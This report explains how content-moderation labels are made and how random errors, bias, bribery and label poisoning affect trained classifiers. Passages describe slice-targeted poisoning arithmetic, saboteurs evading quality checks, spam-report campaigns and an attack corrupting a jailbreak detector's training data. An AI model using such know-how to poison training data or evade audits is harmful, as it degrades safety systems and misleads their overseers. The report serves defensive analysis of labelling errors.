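# Detecting and repairing corrupted labels in content moderation systems

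## How moderation labels are made and turned into a classifier

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online service break its rules, and what to do about them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so moderation classifiers make most of the decisions. These are models trained on labelled posts to predict whether a post breaks a policy. A label is a recorded judgement of whether a post breaks the policy. In this report, a labeller is the source of that judgement, and can be a professional moderator, a crowd worker, a user who reports a post, an outside scoring service or a language model.

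A moderation classifier learns the policy only from its labels. In a large training set, scattered labelling mistakes mostly cancel out, but the classifier can learn mistakes that recur on one kind of post, through a labeller's habit, bias or intent, as if they were part of the policy. Finding and repairing those labels starts with knowing how labels are made.

### From a written policy to a label

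A one-line policy against threats is too general to tell a labeler how to treat a teenager's comment, "You're dead when I get home", under a sister's video of a broken vase. Staff expand the policy into instructions with definitions, subcategories and examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* that TikTok's instructions for a single issue often run to tens of thousands of words and frequently change from month to month. A label from March may therefore follow a rule that the company had dropped by May.

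Next, someone has to select the comment for labelling. Selecting at random wastes effort because violations are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017% (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2023). They combined a random sample with posts that their latest model scored as likely violations and posts on which it was most uncertain, and found up to 22 times more violating examples than random sampling would. The drawback for anyone looking for wrong labels is that a violation to which the current model confidently gives a low score can enter only through the random sample, so few of these errors get corrected.

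The comment now joins a reviewer's queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the company's software routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard cases to policy specialists. The reviewer decides whether the comment is a threat and records which policy it breaks. That decision determines what happens to the comment and also becomes training data, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

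Some posts get several labels, which the platform has to merge. TikTok gives straightforward issues such as clickbait to one annotator and has quality staff recheck a random sample. For sexually suggestive content, two annotators work independently, and a third breaks any tie. If three people each mislabel 10% of posts, and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8%. Merging helps much less when reviewers share the same errors. If all three learned in the same training session to read sibling jokes as threats, they will mislabel the same jokes, and a majority vote won't correct them.

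### What each kind of labeller sees

Whether a labeller can tell that a comment is a joke depends on what they are shown. Meta sometimes gives its reviewers extra information, for instance that a word with a history as a slur can also be a term of self-empowerment among the people it once targeted. Crowd workers often get less. The raters behind Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments from news sites, saw each comment without the one it replied to, as Yue (2026) notes in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. Most of those comments have four raters, and a comment counts as toxic when at least half of them chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

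Users who report a post see it in context and may know the people involved. But they are not trained in the policy, and some have a stake in the outcome. Their report is a complaint, which becomes a label only if the platform treats it as one. Meta uses both people and software to handle reports, and when the software can analyse the post, the decision whether to act is automated.

Outside services also supply labels. The best known is Google's Perspective API, which returns a toxicity score for a piece of text. For years it was the standard tool in research on toxic conversation. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built it, has set 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Yue expects researchers to use language models to measure toxicity next.

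A language model works from a prompt, which contains written instructions and whatever version of the post the engineers supply. TikTok's labeller receives a video's title and other text, a transcript of the speech and 16 still frames. It gets no sound, so it misses violations that are only audible, and it can miss fast movements that happen between frames.

### Training, loss and out-of-sample prediction

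The labelled comment goes into the training set along with perhaps millions of others. TikTok trained one of its models on 1 to 5 million human-labelled videos per issue, about a tenth of which were violations.

For each post the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the post violates the policy. Training compares that score with the label by means of a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the label the post carries. The standard choice is

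loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to that label. If *p* is 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and if *p* is 0.1 it is 2.30. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, in many small steps, so that the average loss over the training set falls. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. If a reviewer marked the teenager's comment as a threat and the model scores it at 0.1, the loss is 2.30 and training pushes the score up, usually taking the scores of similar comments with it.

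A large model can also memorise its training posts, including their wrong labels, so its score on one of those posts is poor evidence of whether the label is right. An out-of-sample prediction avoids this problem because it comes from a model that was not trained on the post. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training set in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They flagged every post whose label differed from the prediction, then audited a random sample of the flagged posts. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, they had all the flagged posts relabelled.

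### Thresholds and error rates

The platform must set a threshold before it can act on a score. If it removes comments that score above 0.8 and the teenager's comment scores 0.83, the comment is removed. Because the comment was a joke, its removal is a false positive. A higher threshold would have left the joke up, but it would also have left up some real threats, which are false negatives. Meta made this tradeoff in early 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and it then required more confidence before removing a post.

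The usual error rates all come from four counts. These are invented, for 100,000 posts of which 1% break the policy:

| | Breaks the policy | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 300 | 98,600 | 98,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, here 700 of 1,100, or 64%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 70%, and the false negative rate is the remaining 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 400 of 99,000, or 0.4%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is 99.3%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

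This is why a concentrated mistake is easy to miss. If the classifier wrongly flags another 100 posts, all in a dialect with only 300 harmless posts that day, then at least a third of the harmless posts in that dialect are flagged. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 99.2%.

Published error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve hit a post that broke no rule. Meta had earlier reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all posts, including hundreds of billions that nobody ever proposed to remove.

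### Appeals and reports come back as labels

The teenager appeals, a second reviewer sees the joke, and the platform restores the comment. At TikTok, the corrected label then goes back into the training data. Appeals could supply many such corrections. Since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the European Commission says platforms reversed 30% of them.

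The labels that come back through appeals and user reports are a biased sample. Appeals correct only the wrongful removals that a post's author contests. Missed violations come back mainly through user reports, so a threat that nobody reports stays in the data labeled as acceptable.

### Language models take over the labelling

Until recently people made most of these judgements. In May 2025 Meta was still testing language models on its policies, though it already used them to remove posts that were very likely harmless from review queues. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, keeping people for the riskiest decisions (Meta, 2026). According to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models have since replaced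 half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta plans for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Those models were trained partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals.

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) say the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both can be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still struggle with these cases.

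TikTok's system is the clearest example of using a language model's labels to train another model. A large model, too slow to run on every upload, labels about 200,000 videos a day, and those labels help train the small classifiers that run on the live service. The company accepts the large model's label only when the model's estimated probability of a violation is very high or very low, and sends the remaining cases to people. Chen and colleagues report that this cut human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, with quality no worse than that of people working alone.

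*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety classifier trained without human labels. All of its training labels came from Llama Guard 3, a language model built to screen text. The classifier's developers chose Llama Guard 3 by comparing several candidates on a separately labelled test set. They did not use it to label that test set, because every score would then have measured agreement with Llama Guard 3 instead of correctness.

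Language models make labeling errors of their own. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million Civil Comments posts and compared its labels with the crowd's majority label. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a variant of it, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

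### Where wrong labels can get in

A single labeller's account reaches only the posts in its queue, which on a big platform are a tiny share of the total, but routing can give it a much larger share of the posts in one language. If a specialist queue sends most posts in a language to four reviewers, each supplies about a quarter of the labels the classifier learns from in that language. Where each post gets only one review, there is no second label to compare with the first, and a random quality check may draw very few posts from so small a queue.

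Members of a vendor's team share the same training, so they can all misread the policy in the same way, and a tiebreaker from the same team will confirm the misreading.

A labelling prompt influences more labels than any person does, because changing one sentence affects every label made afterwards. TikTok splits its rules on borderline sexual content into 17 parts and marks a video as violating if the model finds a breach of any of them, so one badly worded part can mislabel a whole type of video. Asking more models does not help much, since Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model usually repeats the first one's label. For this reason, they have people settle disagreements.

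People outside the company can influence labels through mass reporting. If a few hundred people agree to report the same speaker, their reports can look like independent judgements, and a platform that counts reports as evidence will pass their view on to the classifier.

Errors are most awkward in the trusted sample, the small set of carefully labelled posts that a platform uses to check everything else. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing a new AI system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the system made the same mistake as those reviewers, the comparison would count it as correct. Reference labels can also shift over time. When the measured share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% late in 2025, Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in the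 training and working methods of the reviewers who label the sample.

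## Random error, disagreement, systematic error and sabotage

When Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label its Instagram sample, the measured share of nudity rose, though users may have been posting much the same content. Deciding whether the old or new labels were wrong requires a standard, which on a platform is the written policy in force. Many public collections of "toxic" comments have no detailed policy, so researchers use the judgment of a reference group, usually the majority of several raters. The two standards can conflict. For example, a joke between friends may break a strict rule against insults even though nearly every reader finds it harmless.

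Once the standard is fixed, a labeller has an error rate on each kind of post. An error is random if its probability does not depend on what the post says, and systematic if it recurs on a recognisable kind of post, or slice, so that a classifier can learn it. If a moderator mislabels 300 of 10,000 posts, and 400 of the posts are in one dialect, random errors would affect about 12 of those 400. If all 300 errors are in the dialect, the moderator mislabels three quarters of the dialect posts, but the overall error rate is still 3%.

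Two labellers disagree when they give the same post different labels. One of them may have made a mistake, or the policy may not determine which label is correct. Agreement is only weak evidence that a label is correct, since both labellers can be wrong.

Sabotage differs from random error, disagreement and systematic error because it is intentional. The form that matters most here is label poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts training labels to change the trained model.

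### Where an error comes from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers use for unreliable answers. They treat a labeller's tendency to give the correct label as a sum:

tendency = μ(post) + β(post) + ρ(labeller) + σ(labeller, post, occasion)

μ stands for the post's true label, β for how hard the post is for everybody, ρ for how reliable the labeller is in general, and σ for temporary circumstances such as tiredness. A standard formula then converts the total into a probability. For subjective questions, the model allows the true label to differ between people by replacing μ(post) with μ(post) + δ(labeller, post), where δ is a stable difference in how the labeller interprets the post.

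If a moderator is accurate on everything except one dialect, the errors on that dialect barely affect ρ, which describes the labeller's work as a whole. Those errors are part of δ, which also includes defensible differences of opinion. Because the equation has one term for both, statistics on the labels cannot separate a bias from a reasonable minority view, and someone has to consult the policy to tell them apart.

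In the data to which Chew and colleagues applied the model, whether errors seemed to come from difficult items or unreliable people depended on how an error was defined. Four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and had written down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between people (0.30). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier label, they varied far more between people (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four labellers are too few for a precise estimate of how much people differ, and the task was not moderation.

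The second review also suggests an easy test in which moderators judge some of their old cases again, without being told that the cases are repeats. A moderator who made an accidental error will often reverse the decision, while one with a fixed habit will repeat it.

### Four hard cases

Fatigue seems to be the most obvious source of random error, because a tired moderator misses things regardless of the subject. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had to leave the computer about every half hour when labelling hate speech. Another said that how they labelled a doubtful tweet could depend on their mood that day. Mood-related errors cluster around borderline posts, but they go in both directions.

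Fatigue may make labellers more likely to let violations through. At the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, hosted by Germany's federal statistics office (Destatis), researchers reported on tweets that they had sorted at random into ordered batches of 50. The later a tweet came in its batch, the less likely a labeller was to mark it as hateful or offensive, and this held in all five versions of the task. The labellers may have been getting tired, or they may have been getting used to the material.

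Moderators who get tired late in a shift may miss violations. If the queue is shuffled, every topic and dialect is equally likely to come late, so these errors don't affect one more than another. They still aren't strictly random, because they occur only on violations, and a classifier trained on these labels could become slightly too lenient everywhere. If the routing software puts all the Tagalog posts at the end of the shift, the same tiredness causes a systematic error in Tagalog.

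A moderator who reads a dialect as abuse is easier to classify, provided there is a policy. If the policy forbids abuse and a post in African American English contains none, flagging it is an error, and the error will recur. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of who is likely to make this error. In one, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. In the larger set of posts, conservative raters found the African American English posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than other raters did. The association was weak, and for offensiveness it did not appear in the 15-post study. The raters' race made no difference to how offensive they found these posts, so a platform could not identify its problem labellers by race.

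Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs tended to find posts prejudiced against Black people less offensive, and this result was much stronger (a correlation of −0.51). A labeller with both tendencies would flag too many posts in the dialect and too few of the racist ones. The two errors could cancel out, so the labeller's overall flag rate might look normal.

However, Sap and colleagues asked raters for their personal impressions and gave them no policy to apply, so a rater who reported finding a post offensive was not making a mistake. The same answer becomes an error when a platform records it as a judgement that the post broke a rule.

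Suppose a platform used to remove every use of a certain slur but now allows people to use it about themselves. A moderator who missed the change still applies last year's policy and removes those posts. The labels are careful and consistent, and would have been correct a year ago, but under the current policy they are systematic errors confined to one word. The moderator would also pass the repeat test, confirming every decision. Labels that colleagues gave such posts before the change were correct at the time, but they are just as wrong as training data for today's policy.

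The last moderator takes money to approve a group's posts. These errors are systematic and deliberate, but they may not count as label poisoning. If the group only wants its posts to stay up, any damage to the classifier is unintended, and perhaps nobody involved knows that moderators' decisions become training data. It would be poisoning if the group paid in order to make the next classifier allow its posts.

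Well-documented cases of bribery are rare, and the best known concerns advertising accounts. According to a BuzzFeed News investigation summarised in Business Insider's *A Facebook worker reportedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes* (2019), a marketing firm called Ads Inc. paid a Facebook worker to restore accounts that Facebook had banned. A former employee of the firm said that more than one Facebook worker was willing to do this for cash. Information Age's *Facebook fires contractor for reactivating banned accounts* reported Facebook's statement that the worker, a contractor, was no longer with the company and that it was still investigating. The case is evidence only that outsiders will pay for moderation decisions, since nobody has shown that the restored accounts ended up as training labels.

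### One standard, or many

Professional moderators often disagree. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites a set of comments on which two moderators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main dispute in research on labelling is whether to treat such disagreement as error.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that the answer depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should encourage labellers to give their own views. A company that has to apply a content policy should discourage this and have everyone apply the same written rule. To show the difference, they split 60 people into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets:

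| Question put to the group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition disagreed about as much as people asked for their feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which tweets the two groups disagreed on. Those given the definition were probably still relying on their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but agreement does not make the labels correct, because 20 people can all follow the same bad instruction.

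One argument for a single standard is that it is fairer to users, who can expect the same rule whichever moderator they get. Another is that with a written rule, a disagreement means either that a labeller misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and staff can find out which. People outside the company can also read a published rule and object to it. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every post, and that whoever writes them may ignore the people the rule affects most.

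Those who want to preserve differences between labellers object mainly to majority voting. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that voting typically produces the view of Western white men because they outnumber other raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) adds an objection that does not depend on one's view of representation. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different sets of raters, most of the first set may find the phrase offensive while most of the second do not. The merged labels then contradict each other, even if every rater was consistent.

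One alternative to merging labels is to train a model that predicts each labeller's answers separately, using a shared representation of the text. The model can still take a majority vote over its predictions for all the labellers. On seven tasks, one in hate speech and six in emotion detection, this matched or beat training on merged labels. The spread of the predictions also better indicated which posts people would dispute.

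*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose judgements decide how a comment is classified. The operator specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws matching labellers from the training data, predicts how each would rate the new comment, repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the juries' average ratings. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The 14% figure is a useful measure of how much verdicts depend on the reference group, but it cannot show that the new verdicts were better, because there is no further standard to judge them by.

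Recent results are less encouraging about preserving labellers' disagreements as a technical fix. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a public dataset with separate labels for hateful, offensive and normal posts. In this dataset, 42.6% of the disagreement is between "hateful" and "offensive", where many policies draw the line. Accuracy at that boundary did not recover whether models were trained on merged labels, the distribution of votes or each labeller's labels separately.

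*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error only if it was given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. The figure does not transfer to moderation, where a detailed policy settles many questions that chatbot raters have to answer by taste, but it is a good reason not to "correct" every dissenting label without review.

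For a platform that removes posts, the argument for a single standard is stronger. A classifier has to make one decision about each post, and without a rule nobody can say that a moderator applying last year's policy is wrong. Using a jury does not avoid the problem, since someone still has to pick the jurors. A system that faithfully models every labeller will also model a bribed one as just another perspective, an objection that matters more here than in most of this literature. But the critics are right that merging labels destroys information. A platform can enforce one rule and still keep every individual label. If it stores only the majority label, it loses the record of who dissented and on which posts, and with it much of the evidence that a particular labeller is unreliable.

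### A bias that nobody intended

The best-measured example of a systematic error comes from a language model. Yue and co-author Eric Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 over-flags comments containing "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku's flag rate rose from 12% for those without the word to 51% for those that used it four or more times, a far steeper rise than a single rater's.

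These errors are not random. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel a sample in a later batch, only 2.4% of its decisions changed.

Haiku's flags might still be reasonable disagreement, if the model were picking up rudeness that the crowd had missed. Yue and Vance first checked this by looking only at comments on which no rater had voted for toxicity or for any subtype such as an insult. The flag rate still climbed from 8% to 43%. They then examined a subset of replies that other raters had judged with the preceding comment in view, so that they could see whom each reply addressed. Those raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. People with more context found less toxicity, and Haiku was wrong by either group's standard.

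That leaves the question of what Haiku was responding to. Comments full of "you" tend to be arguments, and the model might have been reacting to the quarrel. Length was not the explanation, because the pattern held among comments of similar length. To isolate the pronoun, Yue and Vance changed it and left the rest alone. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, and called the same sentence with "they" not toxic. They then did this with thousands of comments that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic:

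| Change | Kind of comment | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you" to "they", by a fixed rule | replies at least two levels down a thread | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| "you" to "they", by a fixed rule | comments that start a thread | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| "they" to "you", by a fixed rule | replies at least two levels down a thread | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| "they" to "you", by a fixed rule | comments that start a thread | 17.0% | 22.1% |

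A mechanical swap can produce clumsy sentences, so they also had Claude Sonnet write natural paraphrases of the deeper replies. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. The effect also grew with the number of words changed. Changing one word lowered the flag rate on non-toxic comments by 4.8 points, changing two lowered it by 8.7, and changing three lowered it by 13.0, after which the effect levelled off.

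The effect runs in both directions and persists after paraphrasing, so the pronoun itself must cause some of the false flags. For comments with four or more such words, the rewrite removed only 12 points of the 39-point gap between them and comments with none. The rest must come from things that go along with addressing someone directly, such as criticism or a pointed question.

This error also distorts trends across a thread. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12. Rewriting the pronouns removed two thirds of this distortion, but telling Haiku in the prompt that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased it.

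The pattern held across all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested. When set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, every model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more of these words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. Yue and Vance also gave Haiku comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, and asked it each forum's own question about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. Haiku flagged acceptable comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than other acceptable comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, a single "you" had no such effect.

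### Why labels cannot reveal intent

Nobody intended Haiku's bias against the word "you", but someone who wanted a platform to suppress direct replies could submit exactly the same labels.

Moderation decisions alone may not reveal whether a moderator is biased or bribed. Suppose two moderators each review the same 500 posts from one political group, 60 of which break the rules. One sympathises with the group without noticing it, the other takes its money, and both approve the same 55 violations. Any method that uses only the posts, the labels and the labellers' account numbers has identical inputs in the two cases, so it must flag both moderators or neither. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as payments, messages, or what each moderator does after a supervisor explains the rule.

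Intent can still affect how hard errors are to find, because a saboteur can adapt. A saboteur who knows which posts the quality team will recheck can label those correctly and mislabel others, which an honest but biased moderator has no reason to do. Yue and Vance designed their audit so that its estimates stay unbiased even if the labeller knows the reference labels and is trying to skew the results. Some saboteurs make no effort to hide, and their errors are easier to find than those caused by a sincere bias that a whole team shares.

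Spammers have tried to sabotage Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports that a message is "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam this way, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is label poisoning in the strict sense, because the spammers wanted to move the boundary the filter had learned between good mail and bad. Bursztein does not say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any of them worked, so the incidents are evidence that people try label poisoning, but not of how often they succeed.

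A single "not spam" report is weak evidence of sabotage, because some people want newsletters that others consider junk, and their reports reflect honest disagreement. A large volume of such reports from accounts acting together indicates a campaign.

False reports can also make acceptable posts look like violations. Bursztein describes a similar tactic from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores. He advises designers to assume that people will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

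Two attacks from 2026 are borderline cases, because the attacker never touches a labeller's account. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered files submitted to antivirus services so that the services assigned wrong labels, which misled malware detectors trained on them. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted a detector of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a language model's safeguards) by tampering with only 1% of its training data, without any control over the labels.

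## How one labeller's systematic errors change the trained model

The damage a labeller does to the classifier, whatever their motive, depends on which posts they get wrong and how many similar posts other labellers get right.

### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

Take a group of posts that the classifier cannot tell apart, and suppose a fraction *q* of them carry the label "violating". If the classifier gives them all the score *s*, its average loss on the group is

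−*q* ln(*s*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*),

which is lowest when *s* = *q*. Training therefore moves the score towards the group's share of "violating" labels, right or wrong.

Now let *p*(*x*) be the share of posts like *x* that really break the policy. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that a violating post of this kind gets the label "harmless", and *b*(*x*) the chance that a harmless one gets the label "violating". A post can end up with a "violating" label in two ways. Either it breaks the policy and the labeller catches it, which has probability (1 − *a*(*x*))*p*(*x*), or it is harmless and the labeller wrongly flags it, which has probability *b*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)). Adding the two gives

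*q*(*x*) = (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) *p*(*x*) + *b*(*x*).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use this formula to work out which errors a classifier can tolerate. They assume that *a* + *b* is below 1 for every post. If the sum were 1, *q* would equal *b* for any value of *p*, so the labels would carry no information about that kind of post.

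When several people label posts like *x*, the values *a* and *b* are averages across those labellers, weighted by how many of these posts each one labels. A labeller's effect on *a* and *b* therefore depends on how many such posts are in their queue as well as on how they label them.

**Equal errors in both directions.** Suppose labellers miss violations and wrongly flag harmless posts at the same rate *e*, which is below one half. The formula then becomes

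*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½).

Scores shrink towards 0.5 but never cross it. When the error rate *e* is 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.74, and 0.3 becomes 0.38. A classifier that flags everything above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even if *e* varies from post to post, provided it stays below 0.5 and is the same in both directions.

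The guarantee covers only a threshold of 0.5, and platforms often set theirs higher. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.8 and *e* is 0.1, a post with a true probability of 0.85 scores 0.78 and stays up. Lowering the threshold to 0.74 would restore the intended decisions, but no single threshold would do so if *e* varied between posts.

Suppose tired moderators miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts, whatever the topic. If a post has probability *p* of being a violation, they flag it with probability *q* = 0.68*p* + 0.02. A classifier trained on their labels learns to predict *q*, so with a threshold of 0.5 it is too lenient, flagging posts only when *p* is above about 0.71. It still ranks posts correctly because *q* always rises with *p*, and lowering the threshold to 0.36 restores the intended cutoff of *p* = 0.5.

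**Errors that depend on the post** can make the classifier rank posts in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of posts with a certain slang phrase are threats, and labellers miss 60% of those threats. The classifier learns to score these posts 0.32. Posts of another kind, half of which are violations, have accurate labels and score 0.5. The classifier therefore ranks the slang posts lower even though more of them are violations, and any threshold low enough to catch them also catches everything ranked above them. Claude Haiku's over-flagging of comments that contain "you" is the same type of error in the opposite direction.

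Some errors that vary by post are much less harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that label errors don't change how posts are ranked if the errors are most common on borderline posts and become rarer as cases get clearer, subject to a further condition on how the error rates for the two labels differ. They tested a simple case with images of handwritten 6s and 7s, corrupting labels more often the closer an image lay to the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the training labels wrong, an ordinary linear model still classified 94.5% of cleanly labelled test images correctly. A moderator who often mislabels borderline posts may therefore do less harm than one who makes far fewer mistakes, all on one easily recognised kind of post.

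### One labeller and one slice

Suppose a platform trains a classifier on 100,000 posts, 10,000 of which break the policy. Of the 1,000 posts that use a particular slang term, 800 are violations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the classifier can recognise only whether a post uses the term, and flags posts that score above 0.5. With correct labels, posts that use the term score 0.8, so the classifier flags them all. All other posts score about 0.09.

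One labeller passes every violation in the slice and labels everything else correctly. If this labeller handles a fraction *h* of the slice, chosen at random, then *a* = *h* and *b* = 0, so the slice scores 0.8 × (1 − *h*).

| Who makes the errors | Wrong labels | Share of all labels | Score of the slice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0.80 | flagged |
| Labeller with 20% of the slice | 160 | 0.16% | 0.64 | flagged |
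| Labeller with 37.5% of the slice | 300 | 0.30% | 0.50 | on the threshold |
| Labeller with 50% of the slice | 400 | 0.40% | 0.40 | missed |
| Labeller with the whole slice | 800 | 0.80% | 0.00 | missed |
| Errors spread at random over all violations | 800 | 0.80% | 0.736 | flagged |

Once the labeller handles more than 37.5% of the slice, the classifier misses every violation in it, including those similar to posts that other labellers labelled correctly. When the same 800 errors are spread over all 10,000 violations, only about 64 fall in the slice, and the classifier still flags the slice's violations.

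The queue a labeller's posts come from matters much more than how many posts they label. If this labeller takes 1,000 posts from a shuffled queue, about 10 will belong to the slice, the labeller will pass about 8 violations, and the slice will score 0.79. If the routing software treats the slang as a specialism and sends this labeller all 1,000 posts in the slice, the score will be zero. In a specialist queue split evenly between four reviewers, one reviewer who makes this error would lower the score to 0.6, and two would lower it to 0.4.

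The number of wrong labels needed also depends on the threshold. If the platform flags only posts that score above 0.7, perhaps to protect harmless posts, the labeller needs to mislabel only 12.5% of the slice, or 100 wrong labels in total, to bring the score down to the threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to over-flagging. Suppose a dialect slice has 1,000 posts, 200 of them violations, and a labeller marks every harmless post they handle as a violation. If the labeller handles a share *h* of the slice, the slice's score is 0.2 + 0.8*h*, which again reaches 0.5 when *h* is 37.5%. Above that share, the classifier flags all 800 harmless posts.

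These errors are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Trained on correct labels, this crude classifier judges 90.6% of the 100,000 posts correctly. If the labeller marks the whole slice as harmless, the trained classifier misses 800 more violations but stops flagging 200 harmless posts, so accuracy falls only to 90.0%. If the platform tests the classifier on similar posts from the same queues, the same labeller will have mislabelled those posts too. The classifier will then agree with every label in the slice, and its measured accuracy will rise to 90.8%.

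### How far real classifiers follow the arithmetic

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an early work on corrupting one slice of a dataset, measured corruption relative to the slice. The paper's reasoning was that enough wrong labels to overwhelm a slice can still be a small share of the whole dataset, and that the classifier's behaviour elsewhere need not change if the slice is distinct enough.

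In one test from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), wrongly labelled examples from a single slice of the data, numbering at most 10.5% of the training set, reduced a simple classifier's accuracy on that slice to 2.8%. Such corruption became steadily less effective as the slice grew, and was much less effective when the slice was the entire population.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest test to the running example. It begins with an idealised classifier whose prediction for a post depends only on the training posts in the same slice. This classifier makes the fewest errors on its training labels by giving the whole slice its most common label, so flipping just over half of the labels flips every prediction. In the running example, 200 of the slice's 1,000 posts are harmless and already labelled "harmless". The labeller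 therefore brings the "harmless" labels to half of the slice by mislabelling only 300 of the 800 harmful posts, or 37.5%.

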